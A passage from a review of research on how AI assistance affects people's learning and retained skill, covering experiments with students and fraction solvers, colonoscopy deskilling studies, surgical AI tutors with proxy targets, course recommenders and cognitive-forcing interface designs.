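Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite average effect. They gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They allowed half the students to use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account, which about two-thirds of them used. All the students then took a five-question test without help. A week later, they took a ten-question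 test and wrote another essay, again without help. They had not known they would be tested a second time.

Students who could use AI while learning scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3% (0.28 standard deviations, *P* = 0.021). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations, *P* = 0.068), and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher (*P* = 0.083). These later results are less certain.

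More students in the AI group cheated on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the first gain. When they excluded everyone who admitted cheating, the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody cheated in the second week, so the later results don't have this problem, though they are less precise.

A research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 9% had it do the work for them. Most of the rest did both. Essays from the 9% were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they had to write alone, their essays and test scores were slightly worse than those of the students without AI. Students who had asked for explanations stayed ahead on the test. The 9% were only about six students,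 though, so their later scores could be low by chance.

Students who had learned without AI greatly overestimated how much it would have helped them. They thought it would have raised their scores in the second week by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the real effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was close. A trainee who has never had access to AI may therefore expect much more from it than one who has.

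### People who gave up sooner

Unaided performance fell after AI use in all three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 354 people recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" to get each one. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The people who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

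That 17-point gap is too large because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that people with the AI could pass by copying. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, so more of the people who struggled with fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead excluded people who had failed an easy test before the AI appeared. With 585 people in the analysis, the gap shrank to 6 points, 71% in the AI group against 77% (*P* = 0.019), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, the figures were 76% against 89%.

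The participants were adults who had encountered fractions before, so the experiments do not quite test learning something new. They also do not show that anyone forgot how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Lack of practice would be enough to produce the gap, because the people without AI had just done a dozen problems, while many of the others had done few or none themselves. Annoyance at suddenly losing the assistant may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately afterwards and do not know whether the effect would last until the next day.

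Skipping problems matters for a different reason from getting them wrong: anyone learning a job has to spend time on problems they cannot yet solve. Liu and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of instant answers make ordinary work feel slower and harder. If so, a trainee might give up on a difficult claim that she could have worked out. The evidence on skipping is weaker than the evidence on solving problems, because the difference in skipping was unclear in the largest experiment.

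### Why the results differ

The programmers who learned less and the students who learned more both used GPT-4o, so the model can't be the main reason their results differed. The two groups were in quite different situations.

The students had a fixed period for learning and little else to do with it. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but the students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching for information, so the AI gave them more time to study. The programmers and the people solving fractions, however, could finish early. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result does not mean AI will raise learning in ordinary coursework, where students may use it to save time and then do something else. A trainee with forty files waiting is also likely to spend any time she saves on the next file.

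The tests also measured different things. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain carbon capture is reading the material that the test covers, while one who copies the answer to a fraction problem skips the method being tested. The programmers fall somewhere in between, because they could learn concepts from the assistant's explanations but could learn to find bugs mainly by encountering them.

Incentives may have mattered too. The students earned tickets in a cash lottery for each correct answer and knew their performance would count. Liu and colleagues told their participants that payment did not depend on correct answers, and Shen and Tamkin asked theirs to work quickly. Nobody has varied these conditions within one experiment, so how much each contributed is unknown.

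Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments in which people learned with AI and then took a test without it. On average, AI help raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so it does not usually leave people worse off on these tests. But many of the experiments used specially designed tutors, and most of the learners were students. The effect may also differ when the test comes later. Fan describes a trial by Barcaui with 120 students, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

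### Learning from good examples

AI does not always harm learning when it spares people effort. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI made less effort than people who practised alone, but learned more. They taught 2,238 people five principles of clear professional writing. Some then practised by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI.

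People who had practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who had practised alone, and they reported less effort. Yet the letters they wrote without help were better by 0.38 standard deviations, and the advantage was just as large a day later. By then, people who had practised alone were doing no better than people who had not practised at all.

In a later experiment, Lira and colleagues showed some participants a letter that the AI had already rewritten and did not let them practise. They improved as much as those who had used the tool. The best explanation is that a good example shows what a principle such as "make reading easy" means in practice, which is hard to work out from the principle alone.

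An AI model rated the letters for how well they followed the same five principles, so the result partly measures how well people imitated the tool's style. The advantage was smaller when human judges chose which applicant they would rather interview. They preferred letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had practised alone. Lira and colleagues point out that a cover letter shows nearly everything that makes it good, whereas the answer to a calculation does not show how to do it. The claims trainee might learn to write a refusal letter by reading a good one, but she would learn very little from reading only the word "refuse".

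*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of call-centre agents. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before it arrived. Learning from examples may also explain why they stayed faster.

This is some of the most realistic evidence available, because the outages were accidental and the customers were real. But it mainly measures speed, and a quick chat may leave the customer with the wrong answer. The agents had also used the assistant very recently, so the outages do not show what they would remember after six months without it. They also do not show whether the agents could handle a complaint unlike any the assistant had shown them.

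The three-month trial with patent lawyers shows that the same help can have different effects on different learners. The newsletter The Signal reports that lawyers who had used AI outscored those who had not by 0.32 standard deviations on a final task done without it. Juniors who had used AI showed no average gain, but according to Yao, more of them did well and more did badly than juniors who had never had the tool. The researchers who ran the trial suggest that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

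This would explain why averages for novices are often close to zero, and it gives employers a reason to look at each trainee's results separately. However, the lawyers also received training on the best ways to use AI for drafting, according to the trial's public registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, so their results may be better than those of a firm that simply buys licences.

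### Detection after the AI is gone

The evidence on keeping a skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now flag possible polyps on the live video. Doctors who find more precancerous polyps prevent more cancers, so hospitals already record how often each doctor finds one. These records give researchers a measure of unassisted skill that few other jobs have.

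In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at several Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Yao reports that the share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If lost skill explains the whole drop, doctors were missing adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred.

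This study is a good reason to worry, but it was observational, so it cannot by itself show that the AI made the doctors worse. Once a centre has AI, the patients examined without it may be less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients, because of how they are selected. A busier clinic or more tired doctors could also lower detection.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced and had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, while the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Pedersen and colleagues measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

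| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards, neither group performed significantly better or worse than it had at the start. This eases concern about lost skill, but Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, and it did not.

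The 36.3% detection rate in the last phase mostly reflects which doctors did the procedures, rather than a lasting gain. Two of the seven doctors performed more than half of them, and both had been above average from the start. If every doctor had kept to their own original rate, the group would have found polyps in about 170 of the 476 procedures, close to the 173 in which they actually found them.

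Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures after the AI was removed, although the plan was for at least 100 each. For the doctor who did 14, finding a polyp in one more patient would have raised the detection rate by 7 percentage points. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about whether these three lost or gained skill. Its result for less experienced doctors comes largely from the other four.

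Pedersen and colleagues compare the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed with the odds before it arrived, so an odds ratio of 1 means no change. For the less experienced doctors, the ratio was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their detection rate started at 31.9%, so the interval corresponds to a later rate of roughly 27% to 39%, and the trial cannot rule out either a worrying loss or a valuable gain. For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which corresponds to a rate of roughly 23% to 31%.

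The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside both ranges, which suggests that the Norwegian doctors' loss was smaller. But the Polish figure has its own margin of error, and a true loss of two or three percentage points would be compatible with both studies.

They also measured different things. The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, which a laboratory has to confirm. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the doctor judges the size during the procedure. If AI makes doctors less watchful, they would probably miss the smallest growths first, and the Norwegian measure would not detect that.

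The results are also hard to interpret because everyone went through the phases in the same order and there was no separate group that never used AI. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first. They might have been expected to improve with ordinary practice in that time, and a loss caused by AI could have cancelled the improvement.

Their patients had also changed. The median age rose from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15%. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with inflammatory bowel disease, so detection should have risen a little even if skill stayed the same. The published odds ratio for the last phase is adjusted for which doctor did each procedure but apparently not for these changes, so it could hide a small loss of skill.

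The Norwegian trial makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but it does not disprove the Polish finding. Neither result applies much to beginners. All the Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had already learned to look for polyps. A trainee who uses software that marks possible polyps on the screen from the first day may never learn to search the rest of it.

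Endoscopists who use AI also still do most of the job. They steer the camera, inspect the bowel and decide what to remove, while the software adds a mark on the screen. The accountants who forgot how to do their routine tasks had handed them over completely. If the insurer's software starts to settle most claims without the claims trainee's senior colleagues, they may not keep their skills, even though the doctors in Norway did.

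### Whether it matters who does the thinking

Many of these results fit the explanation that people learn only the parts of a task they do themselves. Programmers who handed the coding to AI knew little about the library afterwards. Students who had ChatGPT write their essays showed no benefit a week later. In the second fractions experiment, people who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI.

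Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to measure the thinking more directly. They asked 124 people to solve puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. In the middle part of the experiment, some participants could give up a few points to have the computer reveal the position of one object. The researchers recorded what share of the time on each puzzle a person spent working before asking for help. People who worked alone for a larger share of the time improved more. The number of times they asked for help made no difference once the researchers accounted for this share and for initial ability.

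That suggests a trainee could use the software on every claim and still learn, provided she worked on the claim first. But Wu and colleagues randomly assigned the price of help, not the time people spent thinking, and people who prefer to work things out for themselves may also get better at puzzles quickly. Cheaper help did seem to lead to more requests and smaller improvements, but these differences were weak and could have been due to chance.

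The fractions experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. People in the AI group who never used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, while people without access to AI solved 77%, although both groups had worked alone. Choosing not to use the assistant is very unlikely to have caused the 12-point difference. The people who made that choice were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though the short test at the start had not detected a significant difference. The same kind of selection could account for much of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

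Selection is also a problem over longer periods. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Users with stronger signs tended to improve their ratings more slowly after ChatGPT appeared. But among recent users who had qualified for a major contest that bans AI, those who shifted further towards this style of practice tended to have higher team scores. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds may have favoured people who used AI to practise more over those who used it to practise less. Another possible explanation is that very able people do well however they practise.

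Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using AI are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six, including one that compared hints with full answers. In four of them, the people steered towards doing more of the work themselves scored higher later. In another, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores did not rise. This may mean that doing one's own thinking is not all that matters, or that the students pasted less without thinking more. Experimenters can assign an interface, as Fan notes, but a person can still read a hint without thinking about it, or check a complete answer line by line.

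The cover letter result is harder to fit into the explanation, because people who only read an AI's letter learned more than people who wrote their own. The readers may have been thinking hard, comparing the letter with the principles they had just learned, but nobody measured this. If any successful learning counts as proof that the learner was thinking, no result could count against the explanation. Lira and colleagues offer a better version, in which learning depends both on how much effort people make and on how much they can learn from the material, and AI can reduce the effort while improving the material.

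The explanation also does little to resolve the disagreement about colonoscopy, because the Polish and Norwegian doctors all kept examining the bowel themselves. It is unclear why doing so would have protected one group's skill better than the other's.

The answer therefore probably depends largely on who does the thinking, but the evidence for this hypothesis, while good, is circumstantial. A proper test would assign people different mental steps and check that they carried them out. At the claims desk, one group of trainees might find the relevant policy clause themselves and then see the software's decision, while another group received the clause and made the decision. Months later, both groups would handle new claims without the software, alongside a third group that had never used it.

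## AI systems that choose what trainees practise

In the experiments described so far, someone had already decided what counted as good work. The code had to run, the fraction had to be right and the doctor had to find the polyp. Some training systems also set the standard. They measure certain aspects of a trainee's work, compare them with a benchmark and recommend improvements, or they choose what she should study next. Someone has to define competence even in Shneiderman's quadrant for mastery, where people work independently to build it.

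A trainee and her instructor can depend on such a system without ever accepting a wrong answer from it. If the system reports that she pressed too hard, she probably did. But she may improve on what it measures and neglect something it leaves out, because each measure is a proxy target, a stand-in for the skill her employer wants. The two reliance rates from the claims example cannot detect dependence on a poor proxy, because the trainee has no wrong suggestion to reject.

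### How the Virtual Operative Assistant got its targets

Researchers at McGill University built a tutor called the Virtual Operative Assistant to teach part of brain surgery on a virtual reality simulator. The student tries to remove a tumour from the surface of the brain with as little bleeding and damage to healthy tissue as possible. The student holds an aspirator in one hand to suck tissue away, and forceps in the other to lift tissue and seal blood vessels.

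In *The Virtual Operative Assistant*, Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues (2020) chose what to teach by comparing 28 people they classed as skilled (neurosurgeons and senior trainees) with 22 they classed as novices (junior trainees and medical students). All 50 performed the operation on a simulator, and the researchers used the recordings to calculate 270 measures of force, movement, bleeding and so on. An algorithm then added and removed measures to find the set that best separated the two groups, and ended with four.

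The researchers used these four measures to train a classifier that labels people as skilled or novice. It converts each measure into a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the 50 people. It then multiplies each *z*-score by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and labels the person "skilled" if the total is positive.

| Measure | Weight | When the student gets feedback on it |
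|---|---|---|
| Greatest force with the forceps | −0.60 | First stage (safety) |
| Rate of bleeding | −0.51 | First stage (safety) |
| Average distance between the instrument tips | −1.49 | Second stage (movement) |
| Average acceleration of the forceps | −0.27 | Second stage (movement) |

All the weights are negative, so lower is always better. A good result on one measure can offset bad results on others. Suppose a student keeps her instruments one standard deviation closer together than average, but presses one standard deviation harder and causes one standard deviation more bleeding. If her acceleration is average, her total before the constant is 1.49 − 0.60 − 0.51 = +0.38, which counts towards "skilled".

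Mirchi and colleagues dealt with this by teaching in stages. After each attempt, the student learns how she did on the two safety measures and gets spoken advice and a video of a skilled surgeon. She has to pass both measures before she gets any feedback on movement. The algorithm did much to determine which measures were taught, and it gave most weight to the distance between the instruments. The researchers taught safety first because the neurosurgeons they consulted thought it should come first.

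When the researchers tested the classifier on each person in turn, it put 92% in the correct group, including all the skilled participants. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same 50 people to choose the measures. The pass mark for each measure is also the average of all 50, so a student can pass by beating the average of a group that included 22 novices.

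A deeper problem with targets chosen this way is that a measure can separate experts from beginners without being what makes the experts good. Software might find that the insurer's best claims handlers make few phone calls, perhaps because they can recognise a slow leak from a photograph. If it then scores the claims trainee on making fewer calls, she will stop ringing the plumber and pay more bad claims. Mirchi and colleagues raise a similar worry, that students might learn to "cheat" the algorithm and only appear skilled.

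### The AI tutor against remote instructors

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) tested the tutor on 70 medical students with no surgical experience. Each student did five short practice operations and then a longer, more realistic one. In the breaks after the practice operations, 23 randomly chosen students got feedback from the AI tutor, 24 got feedback from a human instructor and 23 got none. The instructors were two senior neurosurgery trainees. They taught remotely because of the pandemic, followed a script and chose their advice from a prepared list. They did not know what the AI measured.

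Another AI system from the same laboratory, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), scored the operations from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). By the fifth practice operation, the AI-taught students had improved from −0.57 to 0.14. The students with instructors were still at about −0.6, no better than those without feedback. On the realistic operation, the AI-taught students scored 0.53 higher than those with instructors.

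Experts who watched videos of the realistic operation without knowing who had taught each student saw much less difference between the groups. On a seven-point scale, they gave the AI-taught students an average of 4.63 and the instructor-taught students 4.40, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Each assessment favoured one teaching method, because four of the 16 ICEMS measures were the AI tutor's targets and the instructors had taught all six categories on the experts' rating form. The AI tutor's students also improved on eight ICEMS measures that it had not taught. The ICEMS score showed no progress among the instructors' students, even though the experts rated them above the untaught students for handling instruments, respecting tissue and moving economically. A hospital that looked only at the AI score would have missed this difference.

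The AI tutor saved instructors about 53 hours over 13 weeks, but 22 of its 23 students said they would prefer to learn from both an AI tutor and a person.

### Fifty-two unintended changes

The laboratory later reanalysed the recordings to see what else the AI tutor had changed. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, compared the first and fifth practice operations of the 23 AI-taught students and the 23 who had received no feedback, using 14 neurosurgeons as a benchmark. They excluded the 90 of 270 measures that covered only the suctioning of blood, because blood loss varied so much.

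Of the remaining 180 measures, 62 changed significantly in the AI group. Ten of these also changed in the group without feedback. The researchers counted the other 52 as unintended effects of the AI tutor.

The number of significant changes is only a rough guide, because the researchers did not correct for running 180 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce about nine significant results even if nothing had changed. The study found far more than nine, so most of the changes are probably real, but the count does not show which ones. Some quantities also appear twice, once for the whole operation and once for the part spent removing the tumour.

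A more serious weakness is how the researchers attributed changes to the AI. They attributed a change to the AI tutor if it was statistically significant in the AI group but not in the other group. If a measure improved by almost the same amount in both groups, with *P* = 0.04 in the AI group and *P* = 0.06 in the other, the improvement would count as an effect of the tutor, although the tutor had made almost no difference.

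Direct comparisons of the two groups after training avoid this problem. The AI-taught students removed healthy tissue at a lower rate than the untaught students, and they reached the surgeons' benchmark on this measure. But they moved their dominant hands about 6.5 millimetres a second more slowly than the untaught students did, a large gap given that the surgeons averaged 13.5. They also removed tumour more slowly than the untaught students, and the difference was about a third of the surgeons' average rate.

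All three differences had *P* values below 0.001, but the strictest common correction for 180 tests would require a value below about 0.0003. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the slower hand movement and slower tumour removal would meet this threshold, while the reduced damage to healthy tissue would narrowly miss it. This correction is too strict when measures overlap as much as these do, so the reduction in damage is probably real too.

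The untaught students removed tumour faster as they practised, while the AI-taught students showed no significant gain. The AI-taught students may therefore have missed an improvement rather than lost speed. The comparison group had no teacher, and a human instructor who stressed safety might have slowed the students just as much.

The choice of targets is a plausible explanation. The four targets are to reduce force, bleeding, distance and acceleration, and none depends on how much tumour the student removes. In principle, a student who held both instruments still and close together would meet every target without removing any tumour.

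Yet the blinded experts in the 2022 trial gave the AI-taught students 1.35 points more for economy of movement than the untaught students. Students who move slowly may still waste little motion, and slowness may be sensible in someone who has never operated before. The experts were also rating the realistic operation, whereas the slower speeds were recorded in the practice operation. Fazlollahi and colleagues see the discrepancy as a limitation of judging skill one measure at a time. They want experts to weigh the gains and losses before anyone uses such a tutor in formal training. That seems right, because nobody had decided that slower tumour removal was an acceptable trade-off.

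### Instructors who work from the AI's measurements

The McGill laboratory then turned ICEMS into a tutor that gives spoken feedback during the operation whenever a student strays more than one standard deviation from its expert level for at least a second. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) compared this tutor with in-person instructors in a trial with 97 students. By the fifth practice operation, students with the AI tutor had ICEMS scores 0.33 higher than students with instructors. On the realistic operation, neither the ICEMS score nor the experts' overall rating differed significantly between these groups.

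The AI did detect something that the instructors missed. The instructors' students ended up pressing harder with the forceps than they had before any teaching, and it is hard to judge by watching how hard someone is pressing. The blinded experts also rated the AI-taught students higher for controlling bleeding (4.9 points versus 3.69). A system that measures what people cannot see may therefore improve on an instructor's judgement, if what it measures matters.

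Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that the ICEMS score might be interchangeable with expert ratings because the two were significantly correlated. But the correlation was only 0.224, so students' ranks on one account for about 5% of the variation in their ranks on the other. The two experts barely agreed with each other, which must explain some of the mismatch. Their disagreement is a good reason to improve the ratings, but a weak reason to replace them with the AI score. The researchers also acknowledge that a trainee may handle the instruments correctly without removing enough tumour, and that neither assessment focuses on tumour removal.

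*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial in which ICEMS detected errors for all 87 students. Some students heard about their errors from the system's own voice, others heard a neurosurgery trainee read out the system's exact words, and the rest had a neurosurgery trainee explain the errors in his own words. All of them then did a sixth practice operation and a realistic one without help.

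| Trial | Teaching compared | ICEMS score on the realistic operation | Blinded experts' overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlollahi and colleagues, 2022 | AI tutor or remote instructor | AI tutor 0.53 higher | 4.63 or 4.40, no significant difference |
| Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024 | AI tutor or instructor in the room | −0.23 or −0.26, no significant difference | 4.30 or 4.11, no significant difference |
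| Giglio and colleagues, 2025 | AI voice, instructor reading the AI's words, or instructor using his own | −0.35, −0.32 or −0.14, with the last significantly better | None |

The personal explanations worked best on the realistic operation, although overall scores did not differ significantly on the sixth practice operation. One instructor taught everyone in the successful group, so the result may be due to his teaching skill. ICEMS also identified the errors to correct and graded the results, and no group had an instructor without AI. The trial therefore supports adding a person to this AI tutor, but it does not show that a good instructor teaches better with the AI.

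*Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same students' recordings and found evidence that depends less on the AI's overall score. Students given personal explanations removed healthy tissue at a lower rate than those who heard the AI voice. The AI's messages were short and general, such as "Try to avoid damaging the healthy brain surrounding the tumor." A student who hears this learns that something is wrong, but she may still need a person to explain what to do with her hands.

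The instructor controlled the explanation, but he still worked within the AI's targets and could not change what counted as a mistake. He gave feedback only when ICEMS flagged an error, and if it detected several at once, a fixed ranking determined which came first. Davidovic and colleagues treat fewer prompts as a sign of better performance, but this is true only of the errors that ICEMS can detect. At the insurer, this would be like letting a supervisor explain the practice score to the claims trainee but not question whether it should penalise phone calls.

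There is still a case for fixed targets. In their commentary on the trial, *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman (2025) praise the comparison with expert benchmarks because it lets teachers ask how close a student is to competence. They warn that subjective feedback can perpetuate an individual teacher's biases. Like a fixed target, an instructor's private standard is a proxy, but it is harder for others to inspect. The McGill researchers discovered the slower tumour removal only because the simulator had recorded far more than the tutor taught.

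### What the pooled trials add

*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) combined the ICEMS scores from the three McGill trials. The difference was 0.25 in favour of the AI tutors, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.25 to 0.76, and the trials' results differed sharply. The difference fell to zero when the 2022 trial was excluded.

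That average seems to mix results from two tasks. The figure that Hanna and colleagues used for the 2022 trial matches the gap at the end of practice, while their near-zero figures for the other two trials match the realistic operation. Judging by the number of participants, the "expert instruction" from the 2025 trial came from the instructors who read out the AI's words.

Hanna and colleagues found that AI tutoring had a small advantage of 0.20 points in ratings by human experts. About 80% of the weight came from a pilot study of suturing that had a high risk of bias, and the result was no longer significant when they left out any one study.

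*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant difference in technical performance, using three trials with 281 students. Shah and colleagues included a 2025 trial by Sun and colleagues, in which experts rated students with a human tutor slightly higher than those with an AI tutor (4.20 against 3.90). They rightly warn that failing to find a difference does not prove that the two kinds of teaching are equally good.

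Every McGill trial lasted a single session, and the students were beginners who never operated on a patient. The tutors are also simple by the standards of late 2026. A newer system could explain its feedback far better and track more of the operation, but someone would still have to decide which measures to teach.

### Course and skill recommenders

At an insurance office, the software that chooses what people practise is more likely to be a course recommender. It typically gathers courses that might suit an employee and ranks them by a score. It may match course descriptions to her job, look at what similar employees took, or estimate which skills she lacks. The ranking depends on what the score predicts, and it is easy to predict whether she will click on a course and finish it.

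Suppose, with invented figures, that the claims trainee has a 20% chance of clicking on a ten-minute course about polite emails, and a 90% chance of finishing it once she has clicked. Its score is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. A three-hour course on reading plumbers' reports scores 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, so the system ranks it well below the short one. But if finishing the long course would improve her work ten times as much, its expected benefit is 0.45, compared with 0.18 for the short course, and it should come first. The system records clicks and completions automatically, but to measure improvement the insurer would have to test people's unaided work before and after each course.

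Software that ranks courses by skill gap subtracts its estimate of a trainee's level from the level her job requires, and suggests courses where the difference is largest. This sounds closer to what an employer wants, but the estimate is the weak point. If the software treats a finished course as proof of a skill, she can click through a module on water damage and learn too little to tell a slow leak from a burst pipe. Her record would still show no gap, and the software would not suggest the subject again.

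Recommendations can also produce the evidence that seems to justify them. People tend to choose from the top of a list, so a course that starts there gets more enrolments. If the software counts those enrolments as a sign of quality, it will keep the course at the top.

The surgical trials cannot show whether employees accept such suggestions blindly. The students had no choice of targets, and the researchers did not include a bad target to see who would object. An employer's own records will not show this either, because they do not distinguish an employee who compared the top course with five others from one who clicked on it to dismiss a reminder.

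An employer could test for over-reliance by adapting the method researchers used when they gave people wrong advice on mammograms. It would ask employees what they most need to learn, then show randomly chosen groups the same list of courses in different orders. A plausible but unsuitable course would be at the top for some groups and near the bottom for others. If many more people enrolled in that course when it was at the top, including people who had just named a different need, they would be following the ranking over their own judgement. The hardest part would be deciding which course was unsuitable, because nobody can look up the right training plan as they could an invoice number.

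The trainee also can't easily notice what the list leaves out, because she may not know that people study plumbers' reports. This resembles an error of omission at the claims desk. A supervisor who had read her files would probably see what she needed, unless the company judged him by how many suggested courses his staff completed.

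## Tool designs meant to keep people thinking and in control

A supervisor who reads the claims trainee's files may see what she needs to practise, but he can't sit beside her for every claim. Designers have instead tried changing the software so that she does more of the thinking herself. They want her to catch wrong advice while using the tool and to do better later without it. Most experimenters have tested only one aim at a time. People may learn nothing from a design that helps them reject bad suggestions, and designs that teach well may be too slow for live work.

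### Answering before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt quick judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it with advice about food. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a similar-tasting one with less. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. In the ordinary versions the suggestion appeared at once. The researchers compared these with three forcing versions:

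- **Answer first:** people made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Delayed advice:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared 30 seconds later.
- **Advice on request:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Someone who has already chosen an ingredient may wonder why the AI disagrees and read its explanation more carefully. A delay gives people time to form a guess, and those who ask for advice may pay more attention to it.

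When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% of the time in the forcing versions. They chose the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with the ordinary versions and 27% with the forcing versions. People with no AI were right in 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly.

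Forcing made little difference to overall accuracy. People identified the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that people were about five percentage points less accurate with forcing when the AI was right. The stern warning in the claims example had a similar effect.

When advice is given only on request, people may never request it. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), a large study of students' drafts, reports that students took up optional AI help on about 1% of drafts. When the software built the choice of suggestions into the writing process, students selected some on 63% of drafts. A trainee who never asks for help gets plenty of practice, but nobody corrects her if she has misunderstood the policy. If she has forty files waiting, she might instead ask for advice on every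 one.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer documents. They asked 214 people to review AI drafts, such as a news summary and meeting minutes, along with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five plans contained a planted error. After giving a first verdict, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, another had to say what would happen if an important step failed, and a third answered both questions. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

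People who considered the plan's assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who answered the what-if question. But an employer would care more about the comparison with people who clicked "Proceed", and neither group differed significantly from them.

The results on accuracy are harder to interpret because two analyses conflict. In the raw figures, people prompted to consider assumptions judged the drafts most accurately. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, they were the least accurate, with less than half the control group's odds of a correct judgement. The model reverses the ranking of all four groups and the difference in accuracy between flawed and sound drafts, so one of the analyses may have counted right answers as wrong. The prompt improved accuracy if the mistake is in the model, but reduced it if the mistake is in the raw figures.

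### Friction, motivation and habit

Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), but did not like them significantly less. However, people handled wrong suggestions best in the versions they liked and trusted least. An employer who chooses a tool by asking staff which they prefer could therefore easily pick the one that protects them least against wrong suggestions.

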